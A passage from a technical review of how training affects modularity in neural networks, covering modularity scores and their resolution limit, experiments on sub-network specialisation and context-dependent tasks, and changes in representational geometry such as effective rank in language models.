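The agreement within each family is weaker confirmation than it looks. The two downstream measures already agreed in untrained networks, probably because the loss Hessian in a network of this type is calculated from the same derivatives as output sensitivity. The upstream measures agreed only after training, and only a little when dropout and the weight penalties were weak. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the two families, which fits the idea that learning links what a unit detects to what it does.

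The choice of family also affects what appears to make a network more modular. In the five-layer networks, dropout raised $Q$ most in the early layers by upstream measures and most in the later layers by downstream ones. In the wide networks, the $L_1$ penalty seemed to raise downstream modularity, although too strong a penalty damaged learning. These are small networks trained on an easy task, and the researchers think the families may agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

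### The same distinction in language models

Attribution patching, the method Han and colleagues used, combines upstream information from the difference in activation with downstream information from the gradient. Shilov and colleagues also combine the two, and in their smaller run they tried each by itself. Communities passed the ablation tests on 9.9 per cent of prompts with the combined score, 6.3 per cent with gradients alone and 2.7 per cent with activations alone, which was slightly below the rate for shuffled communities.

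Neurons that are highly active on the same prompts therefore seldom formed a group that controlled the prediction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to activations, because the ablation tests measure downstream effects on the output. The shuffled communities also consisted of neurons that the combined score had selected as influential, so they are a demanding baseline for a method that does not use gradients.

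Other studies show that grouping by activity can work. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped features that were active together, where features are directions in a model's activity that a second network has learned to pick out. Ablating the groups changed the model's answers. Groups for concepts such as countries mostly began in the first layer, while groups for relations between them were concentrated in later layers. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), ablating clusters of attention heads that were active together did more damage than ablating random sets of heads in ordinary models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a cluster that looked just as convincing failed this test. Shared activity is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate modules, but ablation is needed to show that they affect the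 model's output.

Researchers can look for modules among directions instead of whole neurons, as Saha and colleagues showed with recurrent networks. They found similar modularity in larger models, where ablating sets of directions separated syntax from semantics in language models and content from style in vision models. A study that clusters neurons could therefore miss growth in modularity among directions.

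### How many groups, and how large

Even with the similarity measure settled, $Q$ has a preferred size of group. This follows from the formula. Suppose two groups have a connection weight of $w_{12}$ between them, and their members' degrees add up to $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. Merging them changes the score by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{w_{12}}{m} - \frac{\kappa_1\kappa_2}{2m^2}$$

so merging raises $Q$ whenever $w_{12}$ is greater than $\kappa_1\kappa_2/2m$, the weight expected between the groups by chance. As the total weight $m$ grows, this expected weight shrinks. In a large enough network it falls below 1, and then a single connection is enough to make two groups count as one.

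Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this in *Resolution limit in community detection* with a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five units, all connected to each other, and a single connection joins it to the next. The network has 330 connections and each clique's degrees add up to 22, so the expected weight between neighbouring cliques is $22 \times 22/660 \approx 0.73$. The actual weight is 1, so merging the cliques in pairs raises $Q$ from 0.876 to 0.888, and maximising $Q$ fails to separate clearly distinct modules. In a ring of 20 such cliques, the expected weight is 1.1, which is more than the actual weight, so the cliques stay separate.

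Two groups joined by one connection may be merged if each has fewer than about $\sqrt{m/2}$ internal connections. For groups with many outside connections, the limit can be as high as $m/4$. The limit can change during training because $m$ depends on the similarities between units, which change even though the number of units does not. If units elsewhere in the layer become more alike, $m$ rises, and two groups may merge even though their own similarities have not changed. Lange and colleagues rarely found more than six groups in a layer of 64 units, and training made little difference to the number. They attribute this to the digits, but the resolution limit may have hidden smaller groups.

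The usual remedy is to multiply the chance term in $Q$ by a resolution parameter $\gamma$. In the ring of 30 cliques, any value above about 1.36 stops neighbouring cliques from merging. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, show that low values merge small groups and high values split large ones. In networks whose groups vary widely in size, there may be no value that avoids both errors, even when other methods find the groups easily.

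Shilov and colleagues used a different score with its own resolution setting, and tried 14 values. With the best single value, they found communities that passed the tests on 5.74 per cent of prompts. Pooling six values raised this to 10.28 per cent, and pooling all 14 raised it only to 10.37 per cent. Limiting communities to 16 neurons instead of 128 lowered the pooled figure to about 6.7 per cent. In the weight-clustering studies, ordinary networks trained on digits passed the shuffle test with 12 groups but mostly failed it with four, so the number of groups can determine whether a network passes.

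The search also adds some noise. Wang ran the same algorithm ten times on one graph of GPT-2's attention heads, changing only the random seed. $Q$ ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. The adjusted Rand index between the first division and the others averaged 0.84, with a low of 0.67. The five induction heads stayed together every time, so some memberships are much more stable than others. With one run of the algorithm at each of two checkpoints of such a model, a rise of 0.02 in $Q$ would be very weak evidence that modularity had grown.

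### Where to draw the line

Methods that start from a task need a cut-off for which neurons count as important. The groups that Han and colleagues found become less distinct as the cut-off loosens from the top 0.05 per cent of neurons to the top 5 per cent. For ablation, the choice of summary matters as much as the cut-off. The table compares accuracy lost on tasks in the same domain with accuracy lost on tasks in other domains, first as a ratio and then as a difference.

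| Neurons ablated (%) | Ratio of losses | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

The smallest sets are the most specialised by the ratio, but the largest are by the difference. The ratio measures how exclusive a set is to its domain, and the difference measures how much more that domain depends on the set than other domains do. Researchers studying training could report either growth or decline in specialisation from the same ablations if they chose the measure afterwards.

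A fixed cut-off can also distort comparisons across training. If a few neurons come to account for most of the model's behaviour, the top 0.1 per cent will account for much more of it at the end than at the start. Overlap between related tasks could then rise simply because the later sets contain fewer neurons that ranked highly by chance. Repeating the analysis with the smallest set of neurons that accounts for, say, half of the total attribution would show whether this is happening.

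Researchers who build graphs must similarly decide which weak links to drop. *Router Prior Bias* (2026), which measures $Q$ between the experts of mixture-of-experts models, keeps the strongest 10 per cent of links and repeats the analysis with 5, 15 and 20 per cent. It also states its resolution setting and tries several random seeds. Readers can then see whether a result depends on one convenient choice.

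### A test on the same checkpoints

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to apply several measures to the same checkpoints, starting with the untrained network. They would need to choose in advance at least one upstream and one downstream measure, the range of resolutions, the cut-offs and the number of seeds. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* is a small precedent because it separately scores how distinctly groups of units respond to inputs and how much each group connects to its own output.

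At each checkpoint, they would compare every score with scores from shuffled tables put through the same search, and use the transfer test to see whether the two families found the same groups. They would then ablate the groups on data not used to find them, alongside random groups of the same size from the same layers. Some tasks would have to differ in their inputs and others in what the network must do with the same inputs, because otherwise the choice of tasks would favour one family.

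If both kinds of score rose above their baselines and the groups increasingly matched, it would be fair to say simply that modularity grew. If only the upstream score rose, that would show that units had come to respond more alike. If both rose but the groups stayed different, the network would be developing two kinds of organisation, and the effect of training on each would have to be explained separately.

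## Which tasks and constraints make modules form

A rise in modularity could have two explanations. Learning might make networks more modular whatever they learn, or modules might form only when a task has separable parts or a network is short of units or connections. Image networks provide some support for both explanations, since clustering grew even in networks that memorised random labels, but relative clusterability was higher when the task split into halves. Small networks make it easier to choose between the explanations because researchers can control both the task and the limits on units and connections.

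### Two sub-networks with a controlled link

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) return to their two-digit experiment with smaller sub-networks and many more conditions. Each sub-network now has 25 neurons, all connected to each other, and receives its own digit for two to five time steps. The task is still to report one of the two digits, depending on their parity, so the sub-networks need to exchange only one bit.

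There are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction, and the researchers include a fraction $p$ of them. This fraction determines the modularity score:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

They measure specialisation in three ways:

- For probing, they freeze the trained network and train a separate one to identify a digit from the activity of one sub-network.
- For ablation, they train a readout to identify both digits from both sub-networks, then mask one sub-network and record how much accuracy the readout loses on each digit.
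- For correlation, they keep one digit the same, vary the other and measure how similar a sub-network's activity remains.

The researchers rescale each result so that 0 means no link between a sub-network and a digit and 1 means the strongest possible link. If $\bar M(m,k)$ is the rescaled link between sub-network $m$ and digit $k$, the specialisation of the whole network is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\left[\bar M(0,0)-\bar M(0,1)\right]-\left[\bar M(1,0)-\bar M(1,1)\right]\right|$$

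Suppose a probe identifies each sub-network's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 28 per cent of the time. Guessing gives 10 per cent, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.2, and $F$ is 0.7. $F$ would be 0 if both sub-networks carried equal information about both digits, or if both favoured the same digit equally.

All three measures showed only weak specialisation even in networks with a $Q$ above 0.4, then rose steeply as $Q$ approached its maximum of 0.5. The formula for $Q$ helps to explain this. A $Q$ of 0.4 is 80 per cent of the maximum, but it leaves about 69 connections in each direction for a task that needs one bit. Nothing in training discourages the network from using the extra connections, and accuracy did increase with the number of connections. Only about six remain at a $Q$ of 0.49 and none at 0.5, so part of the steep rise comes from the scale itself.

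$Q$ also depends on the proportion of connections that run between modules, while specialisation in networks with separate inputs depended mainly on the number of those connections. The earlier, larger networks had about 100 connections between modules at the same $Q$ of 0.49, so two networks can have the same score but very different amounts of communication between modules.

These measures show what information a sub-network contains, which may be more than it uses. Even the ablation test measures the accuracy of a new readout, not the network's accuracy on its own task. A sub-network that received the other digit's identity and ignored it would still count as less specialised. The experiment is therefore better evidence that structural separation does not keep information separate than that it does not divide the computation between sub-networks.

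### What made the sub-networks specialise

The sub-networks specialised only when the two inputs were meaningfully separable. Béna and Goodman varied the probability that both digits were the same. When the digits matched often, the sub-networks did not specialise, because one digit gave a lot of information about the other. Specialisation was stronger when each sub-network received letters from its own part of the alphabet.

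*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations* (2024) gives a more general account of separability. In this theory, variables get separate neurons when their combined values are spread widely enough, even if the variables are statistically related. Increasing how often the two digits match makes unequal pairs rarer but does not exclude any until the digits always match, so it tests statistical dependence more than range. Removing some pairs entirely while keeping the others equally common would test the theory more directly.

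Limited resources also encouraged specialisation, but which limit mattered most depended on the inputs. When each sub-network received a different digit, it could get information about the other digit only through the connections between the sub-networks, so having few connections mattered most. When both sub-networks received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons, appearing when a sub-network was too small to identify both digits alone.

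The output design also affected specialisation. A five-neuron bottleneck before the output increased it, perhaps because the sub-networks had to do more of the processing themselves. Giving each sub-network its own output, and using the more confident one's answer, reduced specialisation. In those networks, one sub-network often made all the decisions, so it had to identify both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that having one sub-network decide while the other provides context is itself a kind of specialisation, which their measures don't detect.

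Specialisation also changed while a trained network was processing a single pair of digits. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the sub-networks began to communicate and then stayed level. Specialisation kept falling when the researchers added changing noise to the digits, which brought new information at each time step. When the digits appeared at different times, both sub-networks specialised in the first until the second appeared. To compare checkpoints, researchers would need to measure specialisation at the same time step in each, or they could mistake these changes for an effect of training.

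All of these networks learned the task to some degree, but only some specialised. This is evidence against the idea that learning generally produces functional modules. The experiment provides less evidence about structural modules, because the researchers divided the networks into sub-networks in advance.

### When units specialise by context

A context-dependent task requires different responses to the same thing in different situations. For example, a shopper should choose a ripe banana to eat now but an unripe one to eat later in the week. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, trained networks with one hidden layer on tasks of this kind. They did not divide the hidden layer in advance or limit its wiring.

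Let $r$ be 1 for a ripe banana and 0 for an unripe one, and let $c$ be 0 for "now" and 1 for "later". The shopper should choose a banana only if $r$ and $c$ differ. No weighted sum of $r$ and $c$ can separate the right choices from the wrong ones, but two hidden units can:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, r-c) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, c-r)$$

The first unit is active only for a ripe banana now, and the second only for an unripe banana later. Adding their outputs gives the right answer. Each unit is inactive in one of the contexts, so the network has a module for each context.

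The solution can also be described as a split by ripeness, since $h_1$ responds only to ripe bananas and $h_2$ only to unripe ones. With more features and tasks, splitting the problem by ripeness or size works for only some tasks, while splitting it by context always works because each task is simple within one context. Johnston and Fusi calculated that the number of workable alternatives falls quickly as a network has to learn more tasks.

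Their networks usually dealt with two contexts, three yes-or-no features that determined the answer, and four irrelevant features. Each network learned between one and 20 tasks at once. The researchers also varied how the inputs represented the features. In low-dimensional inputs, each feature had its own direction. In high-dimensional inputs, each direction stood for a particular combination of features, such as a large ripe banana in the "now" context.

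| Inputs | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Units specialise by context | Units specialise by context |
| High-dimensional | No modules | Contexts use separate directions, but units stay mixed |

Whether single units specialised therefore depended on the inputs and not on the number of tasks. High-dimensional inputs already separate every combination of features, so the network can solve the task with a weighted sum and does not need to divide it. To map where one outcome gave way to another, the researchers counted a network as having specialised units if these made up more than 5 per cent of the hidden layer. A network could pass this low threshold while most of its units remained active in both contexts.

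To find out why the inputs mattered, Johnston and Fusi split intermediate inputs into a low-dimensional part and a high-dimensional part and trained separate networks on each. In networks trained on the whole inputs, specialised units began to disappear at the point where the high-dimensional part became faster to learn from. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from the high-dimensional part, and specialised units then survived with more strongly mixed inputs. Networks seem to develop whichever solution they can learn fastest, which is modular only under some conditions.

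Modules helped or hindered later learning depending on the rules of the new context. Networks with low-dimensional inputs, which had developed modules, learned a new context faster if it followed the same rules as an old one. If the rules were unrelated, networks with high-dimensional inputs could learn faster. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) extends the main result to complex behaviour more generally, with context-dependent tasks as one example.

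A network can also learn a context-dependent task without forming modules. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) explains that if a network's output weights start out strong, training changes little else. The hidden units keep their random responses, and training adjusts the output weights to combine them. This is called lazy learning, while learning that reshapes the hidden layer is called rich learning. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* found the same contrast in convolutional networks, whose hidden layers reflected the task's structure only after rich learning.

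In lazy learning, a network can become more accurate without becoming more modular. One could argue that modules should form only where the weights change, and that these hidden layers barely changed. The general claim would then apply only to rich learning, and Johnston and Fusi's results show why even this narrower claim needs testing on tasks that do not favour a division.

### Networks that learn many tasks

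Research on modules in multitask networks goes back at least to 2019, when Yang, Joglekar and colleagues published *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*. They trained each recurrent network to perform 20 tasks involving working memory, decisions, categories and inhibition, and found that units could form clusters specialised for different cognitive processes. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues reported that image networks trained on faces and objects spontaneously developed functional specialisation. Béna and Goodman cite that study as evidence that training on several tasks can produce modules.

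The tasks in such sets often share steps. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that recurrent networks develop patterns of activity for subtasks such as memory and categorisation and reuse them in several tasks. Csordás and colleagues mostly failed to find this kind of reuse, but they looked for shared weights rather than shared patterns of activity.

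Multitask training alone does not guarantee specialised units. Saha and colleagues trained the recurrent networks described earlier with two activation functions: softplus, which gives only positive values, and tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. For two unrelated tasks, 74 per cent of softplus units specialised in one or the other, compared with 30 per cent of tanh units. The double-dissociation indices given earlier, zero for units and up to 0.47 for directions, came from the tanh networks. The softplus networks had indices of 0.59 for units and 0.70 for directions found by the same method. The activation function therefore had a large effect on whether the modules lined up with individual units, and a smaller effect on whether the tasks were separable at all.

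Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, tested whether the number of tasks affects structural modularity. They used tasks from the same set of 20 and calculated $Q$ regularly during training from the absolute values of the recurrent weights. $Q$ had no clear relationship to the number of tasks in networks with 64 or 32 units, but in networks with 25 or 16 units, it was higher for those trained on more tasks. Networks trained on only three tasks scored within the range of the others at 64 units and well below it at 16.

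Average performance was also lower in the networks with 25 and 16 units, which were too small to learn many tasks well. The effect of adding tasks on modularity was therefore strongest where learning was least successful. This is hard to explain if modularity follows from learning, but it fits the idea that networks divide their units when they have too few. However, the higher scores may come only from more uneven weights. The shuffle test that Filan and colleagues used would show whether they do.

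The order of learning may also matter. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compared recurrent networks trained on one task, on several at once and on several in sequence. Training on several at once gave higher modularity than training on one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Training in sequence gave the highest modularity, and these networks lost less performance when the researchers pruned selected connections.

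Wu and Gu also compared two ways for networks of 84 units to acquire recurrent connections. Some began with none and gained ten every 500 batches until they had 800, while others had all 800 from the start. The growing networks ended up more modular whether the researchers placed connections at random, by distance or by a mixture of the two. The final number of connections was the same, so it cannot explain the difference, but the growing networks did most of their learning with fewer. Their performance also depended more on how modular they were.

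A direct penalty on connections can have a similar effect. In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, recurrent networks trained to recognise human activities developed four distinct modules under a wiring penalty, but not when trained for task performance alone. Removing a module harmed some subtasks much more than others. *Growing Brains* found that a brain-inspired training method made units with similar functions settle near each other and connect. These studies show that modules can form under pressure to economise on wiring, which an ordinary training loss does not include.

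### Growth with one task and enough units

In small networks, the strongest evidence for a general effect of learning comes from a single memory task. Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, studied Hebbian networks, in which some connections keep changing as the network is used. At each step, the network received a list of 100 numbers and had to decide whether it matched the list from five steps earlier. The researchers gave the hidden layer 120 units so that it would have enough capacity. They trained 120 networks for 1,000 epochs and tested them every ten epochs.

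At each test, the activity was divided into 50 windows of 50 time steps, and every pair of units was correlated within each window to look for communities. Modularity rose almost continuously through training, while the number of communities fell sharply early on. The communities were faintly visible by epoch 10, clearer by epoch 200 and strongly contrasting by epoch 770. All the networks were the same size, so the study cannot show whether fewer units would have increased the effect.

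The meaning of this rise depends on how the correlations changed. Early in training, most units were almost perfectly correlated. A network whose units are all connected equally strongly has no groups, so its $Q$ is close to zero. The correlations then moved towards zero, which created differences that the algorithm could use to group units. Some of these differences would arise by chance, because two unrelated signals measured at 50 independent points typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. Shifting each unit's activity in time and repeating the analysis would show how high $Q$ gets when units differ but do not form real groups.

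Within each network, the correlation between modularity and accuracy over windows of 100 epochs was close to 1 in the middle of training and about 0.6 near the end. Both were rising over time, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. Comparing different networks at the same epoch avoids this problem. In that comparison, more modular networks were more accurate early in training but less accurate in the middle and late stages. Gu and colleagues suggest that strong modules may limit what a trained network can represent. If so, modularity could keep growing after it has stopped being useful.

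The researchers also measured flexibility, or how often units changed groups from one window to the next. Within each network, flexibility rose with accuracy, but among trained networks, the less flexible ones tended to perform better. Flexibility's relationship with accuracy was strongest earlier in training than modularity's was. Flexibility may therefore be an early sign of modules, although the timing does not show that changing groups causes modules to form.

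### Separating the task from the learning

Changing the task usually changes other things too, such as how quickly a network learns and how accurate it becomes. To separate these effects, researchers could give networks the same stimuli and the same number of yes-or-no answers but different rules. Johnston and Fusi's stimuli would suit this well. One group would learn context-dependent tasks. Another would learn random answers to the same combinations of features, so that splitting the problem by context would give no special advantage. A third would learn rules that ignore context. Each group would include networks with low- and high-dimensional inputs and with hidden layers ranging from barely large enough to much larger than necessary.

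Researchers would compare the groups at equal accuracy as well as after equal numbers of training steps, because the random answers would probably take longer to learn. Counting units that are active in only one context would favour the context-dependent group, so they would also calculate $Q$ from weights and from activity. They would compare these scores at every checkpoint with those of the untrained network and shuffled copies. They would also repeat the experiment with strong initial output weights, to separate the effect of becoming more accurate from that of reshaping the hidden layer.

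If modularity rose above its baselines by a similar amount in every group at the same accuracy, learning itself would be the better explanation. If it rose only with context-dependent tasks or very small hidden layers, those conditions would be the cause. If it rose a little in every group and much more in some, the rise in networks that learned random answers with ample units would show how much comes from learning alone.

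## How the geometry of representations changes during training

In some of Johnston and Fusi's networks, each context came to have its own directions of activity, but individual units did not specialise in one context. Many studies of training examine only the arrangement of activity patterns, called the network's representational geometry, and some score it with the same $Q$ that other researchers use for groups of units. A report that modularity rose during training may therefore refer to the patterns or to the units. Researchers disagree about whether a network with more orderly geometry is also more modular.

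### Graphs whose points are images

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity*, built graphs in which each point is a test image and not a unit. They ran 500 CIFAR-10 photographs through an image network and recorded each layer's activity pattern for every photograph. They then linked each photograph to the three others with the most similar patterns, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

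$$S_{jk} = \frac{r_j \cdot r_k}{\|r_j\|\,\|r_k\|}$$

where $r_j$ is the layer's pattern for image $j$. The groups are the true labels, so all the cats form one group and all the trucks another.

The labels fix the groups in advance, so the score avoids the inflation caused by searching for the best division. Links drawn at random would score about zero. With ten classes of equal total weight, $Q$ is the share of link weight that stays within classes minus 0.1. A score of 0.6 would mean that 70 per cent of the weight joins images with the same label. However, the score cannot reveal any grouping other than the labels.

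$Q$ was about the same in every layer of untrained networks, but in trained networks it generally rose with depth. Lu and colleagues tracked $Q$ during training by saving a ResNet18 and a VGG16 after each of the first 30 epochs. It rose almost in proportion to accuracy in the deep layers and stayed nearly flat in the shallow ones.

Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, drew the links differently. Their method reconstructs each image's pattern as a weighted sum of a few other images' patterns, and the size of each weight sets the strength of a link. If the patterns for cats all lie in one low-dimensional part of the space, a cat's pattern will be best reconstructed from those of other cats. They calculated $Q$ at every epoch with the images grouped by their true labels. $Q$ was higher in deeper layers, and it levelled off earlier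 in training in shallow layers. They show this for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and report the same result in other architectures.

Both scores measure class separation, the degree to which a layer responds similarly to images with the same label and differently to images with different labels. In a classifier, this almost has to grow near the output, because the network is trained to get labels right and its last layer can identify a class only from weighted sums of the activity it receives. The growth of $Q$ in deep layers is therefore good evidence that the network learned the labels, but no evidence that the units formed groups.

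Class separation helps to show what a layer contributes. When Lu and colleagues removed layers from a smaller VGG and retrained it on CIFAR-10, removing a layer that had raised $Q$ by 0.01 lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and removing one that had raised it by 0.16 lowered accuracy by 0.57 points. On CIFAR-100, removing layers that had raised $Q$ by 0.08 and 0.26 lowered accuracy by 0.37 and 2.11 points, respectively. These results concern whole layers and would be the same however the units inside a layer divided the work.

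### Separate classes without specialised units

Suppose a layer of four units represents cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The table shows each unit's activation for each class in two versions of the layer. Some activations are negative, which is possible with functions such as tanh.

| Image | Specialised layer | Mixed layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Dog | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
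| Ship | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Truck | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |

In both layers, every pattern has length 1 and any two different patterns are at right angles. The patterns for two cat images have a cosine of 1, and those for a cat image and a ship image have a cosine of 0. If each class has the same number of images, every link joins images of the same class, and $Q$ is 0.75, the maximum for four equal groups.

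In the specialised layer, removing the first unit erases the representation of cats without affecting the other classes. The mixed layer separates the four classes perfectly, but each unit's activation differs between them only in sign. Removing any one unit leaves four distinct patterns. Removing more can make classes indistinguishable, but only in pairs or all together, so removing units never damages one class while sparing the others.

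The mixed layer is a rotation of the specialised one. The rotation changes which unit responds to what but preserves every length and angle, so a score that depends only on lengths and angles is the same for both layers. This applies to the image graphs in both 2021 studies, since the best way to reconstruct one pattern from the others also stays the same under rotation.

The mixed layer still has modules in the sense that removing all activity along the direction of the cat pattern would erase its representation of cats and nothing else. The direction-based ablations that Saha and colleagues used could detect such modules. Class separation is therefore better evidence of modules among directions than of modules among units.

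Units can also specialise without separating the classes. In the networks that added two digits, Hod and colleagues found first-layer clusters that each responded to one half of the picture. This specialisation need not bring the representations of pictures with the same answer closer together, so the flat $Q$ in shallow layers does not rule out modules forming there.

### How many dimensions a layer uses

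Effective rank describes geometry without using labels. To calculate it, researchers put the activity patterns for many inputs into a matrix, one pattern per row, and find the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how far the patterns spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each value by their total gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

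$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values each have a share of one half, so the entropy is $\ln 2$ and the effective rank is 2. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4. If the four values are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank falls to about 2.6, because the patterns spread mostly along one direction.

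*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of image models for pathology, uses this version. Several studies of language models subtract the average pattern, then use the variance along each direction, which is proportional to the square of the singular value. Squaring gives the large values more weight, so the last example would give about 1.3 instead of 2.6. Effective ranks can be compared across studies only if the studies used the same version.

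The two four-unit layers above both have an effective rank of 4, or 3 after subtracting the average pattern. More generally, effective rank has no fixed relationship to unit modules. In a layer of 64 units that all rise and fall together, the effective rank is 1 and there are no modules. If the units form two unrelated groups of 32 exact copies, the effective rank is 2 and there are two clear modules. If all 64 units vary independently and equally, the effective rank is 64 and there are again no modules. Modularity can therefore grow while effective rank rises, as units that all did the same thing split into groups, or while it falls, as independent units form groups of copies. The first may have happened in the memory networks that Gu and colleagues studied, since most of their units were almost perfectly correlated early in training.

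### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank during the training of two families of language models with public checkpoints, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion). At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model, recorded the last layer's activity at the end of each text, where the model predicts what comes next, and calculated effective rank from the variances.

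The model's loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank changed direction twice.

| Phase | Effective rank | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Collapsed quickly while the learning rate was rising | Produced repetitive text that ignored the context |
| Expansion | Grew to two or three times its low point | Came to match the frequencies of short phrases in its training data |
| Compression | Fell again as activity concentrated on the strongest directions | Improved sharply at factual questions |

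The phases appeared in both model families, and in the middle layers as well as the last. They also appeared in a second measure, based on how quickly the variances fall off from largest to smallest. More phases may follow, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

Li and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing the probability the Pythia models gave to answers with the probability expected from counting phrases in the training data. For each word, they used the longest preceding phrase that also occurred in that data, and 72 per cent of these phrases were at most four words or word pieces long. The match between the two probabilities peaked late in the expansion phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose through both expansion and compression. Accuracy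 on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without offering choices, rose mostly during compression.

The researchers conclude that representations expand as a model learns short-range statistics and compress as it learns to use longer contexts. The timing is consistent with this, but TriviaQA mainly tests whether a model knows a fact, so a higher score doesn't show how much of the text the model used. The researchers describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

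Their ablations also show that effective rank is a poor guide to what a network needs, because most of the useful information lies outside the high-variance directions that dominate the measure. Pythia-1B answers 83.8 per cent of the SciQ questions correctly. It still scored 84.9 per cent after they removed the ten directions with the most variance, but only 22.5 per cent when they kept those ten alone, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. In the larger OLMo-2 model, keeping only the top ten lowered accuracy from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent.

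#### A possible cause

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained to choose among classes, much as a language model chooses the next word. The model first separated the common classes. Its activity then spread out as its predictions for those classes became more confident. The rare classes separated last. Because the model had more classes than dimensions, it reused the directions that were already strongest, and effective rank fell.

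Compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for all of them. With squared-error loss instead, effective rank only rose and then levelled off. The phases can therefore result from unequal word frequencies and a shortage of dimensions, without units dividing into groups. This is a reason not to treat compression as a sign of modules, although real transformers are far more complicated than this model.

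#### Later fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also measured an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three further stages of training. Effective rank rose when the model learned from example answers and again when it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics. After this last stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems within 16 attempts than before, but fewer within 256. The researchers suggest that compression made its answers less varied.

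In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) found a different effect of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast series of numbers. When they started from random weights, the effective rank averaged over its 28 layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. When they started from the pretrained model, the average fell from about 50 to about 27, although effective rank rose in the middle layers and fell only in the early and late ones.

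The run from random weights agrees with the early collapse that Li and colleagues saw. The run from pretrained weights shows that learning from examples doesn't always raise effective rank, though switching from text to numbers is a much bigger change than learning to follow instructions. Effective rank also depends on the inputs. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model had an effective rank of about 50 on the number series and about 165 on ordinary text. Measuring two checkpoints on different inputs could therefore show a large change even if the network had stayed the same.

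#### Links to performance

If effective rank tracked the growth of useful structure, it should help predict a model's performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested this in 108 language models with up to 75 million parameters, using the effective rank of the output weights rather than of the activity, and found it "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) used 90 checkpoints to predict scores on other tasks from how well each model predicted text. In one cross-validation test, adding eight measures of geometry raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.873 to 0.913. These links are modest, and neither study shows that better performance came from modules.

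### How the choice of checkpoints changes the trend

When a measure falls, rises and falls again, correct measurements can show different overall trends depending on where they start and stop. Suppose a model's effective rank is 300 before training, 50 after the collapse, 130 at its later peak and 90 at the end. Over the whole of training, it falls by 70 per cent. Researchers whose first checkpoint came just after the collapse would report a rise of 80 per cent, and those who started at the later peak would report a fall of about 30 per cent.

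Li and colleagues fine-tuned a series of OLMo-2 checkpoints to study the effects of longer pretraining. In that series, more pretraining was associated with a higher effective rank, although the general account is that pretraining moves into compression.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the sequence of three phases in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. For each of 96 long documents, they estimated how many directions the activity varied along across words, using $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. This equals $k$ when the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions. Across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, the estimate dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. This supports the three phases with a different measure and different texts, though Li and colleagues had already studied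 this model family.

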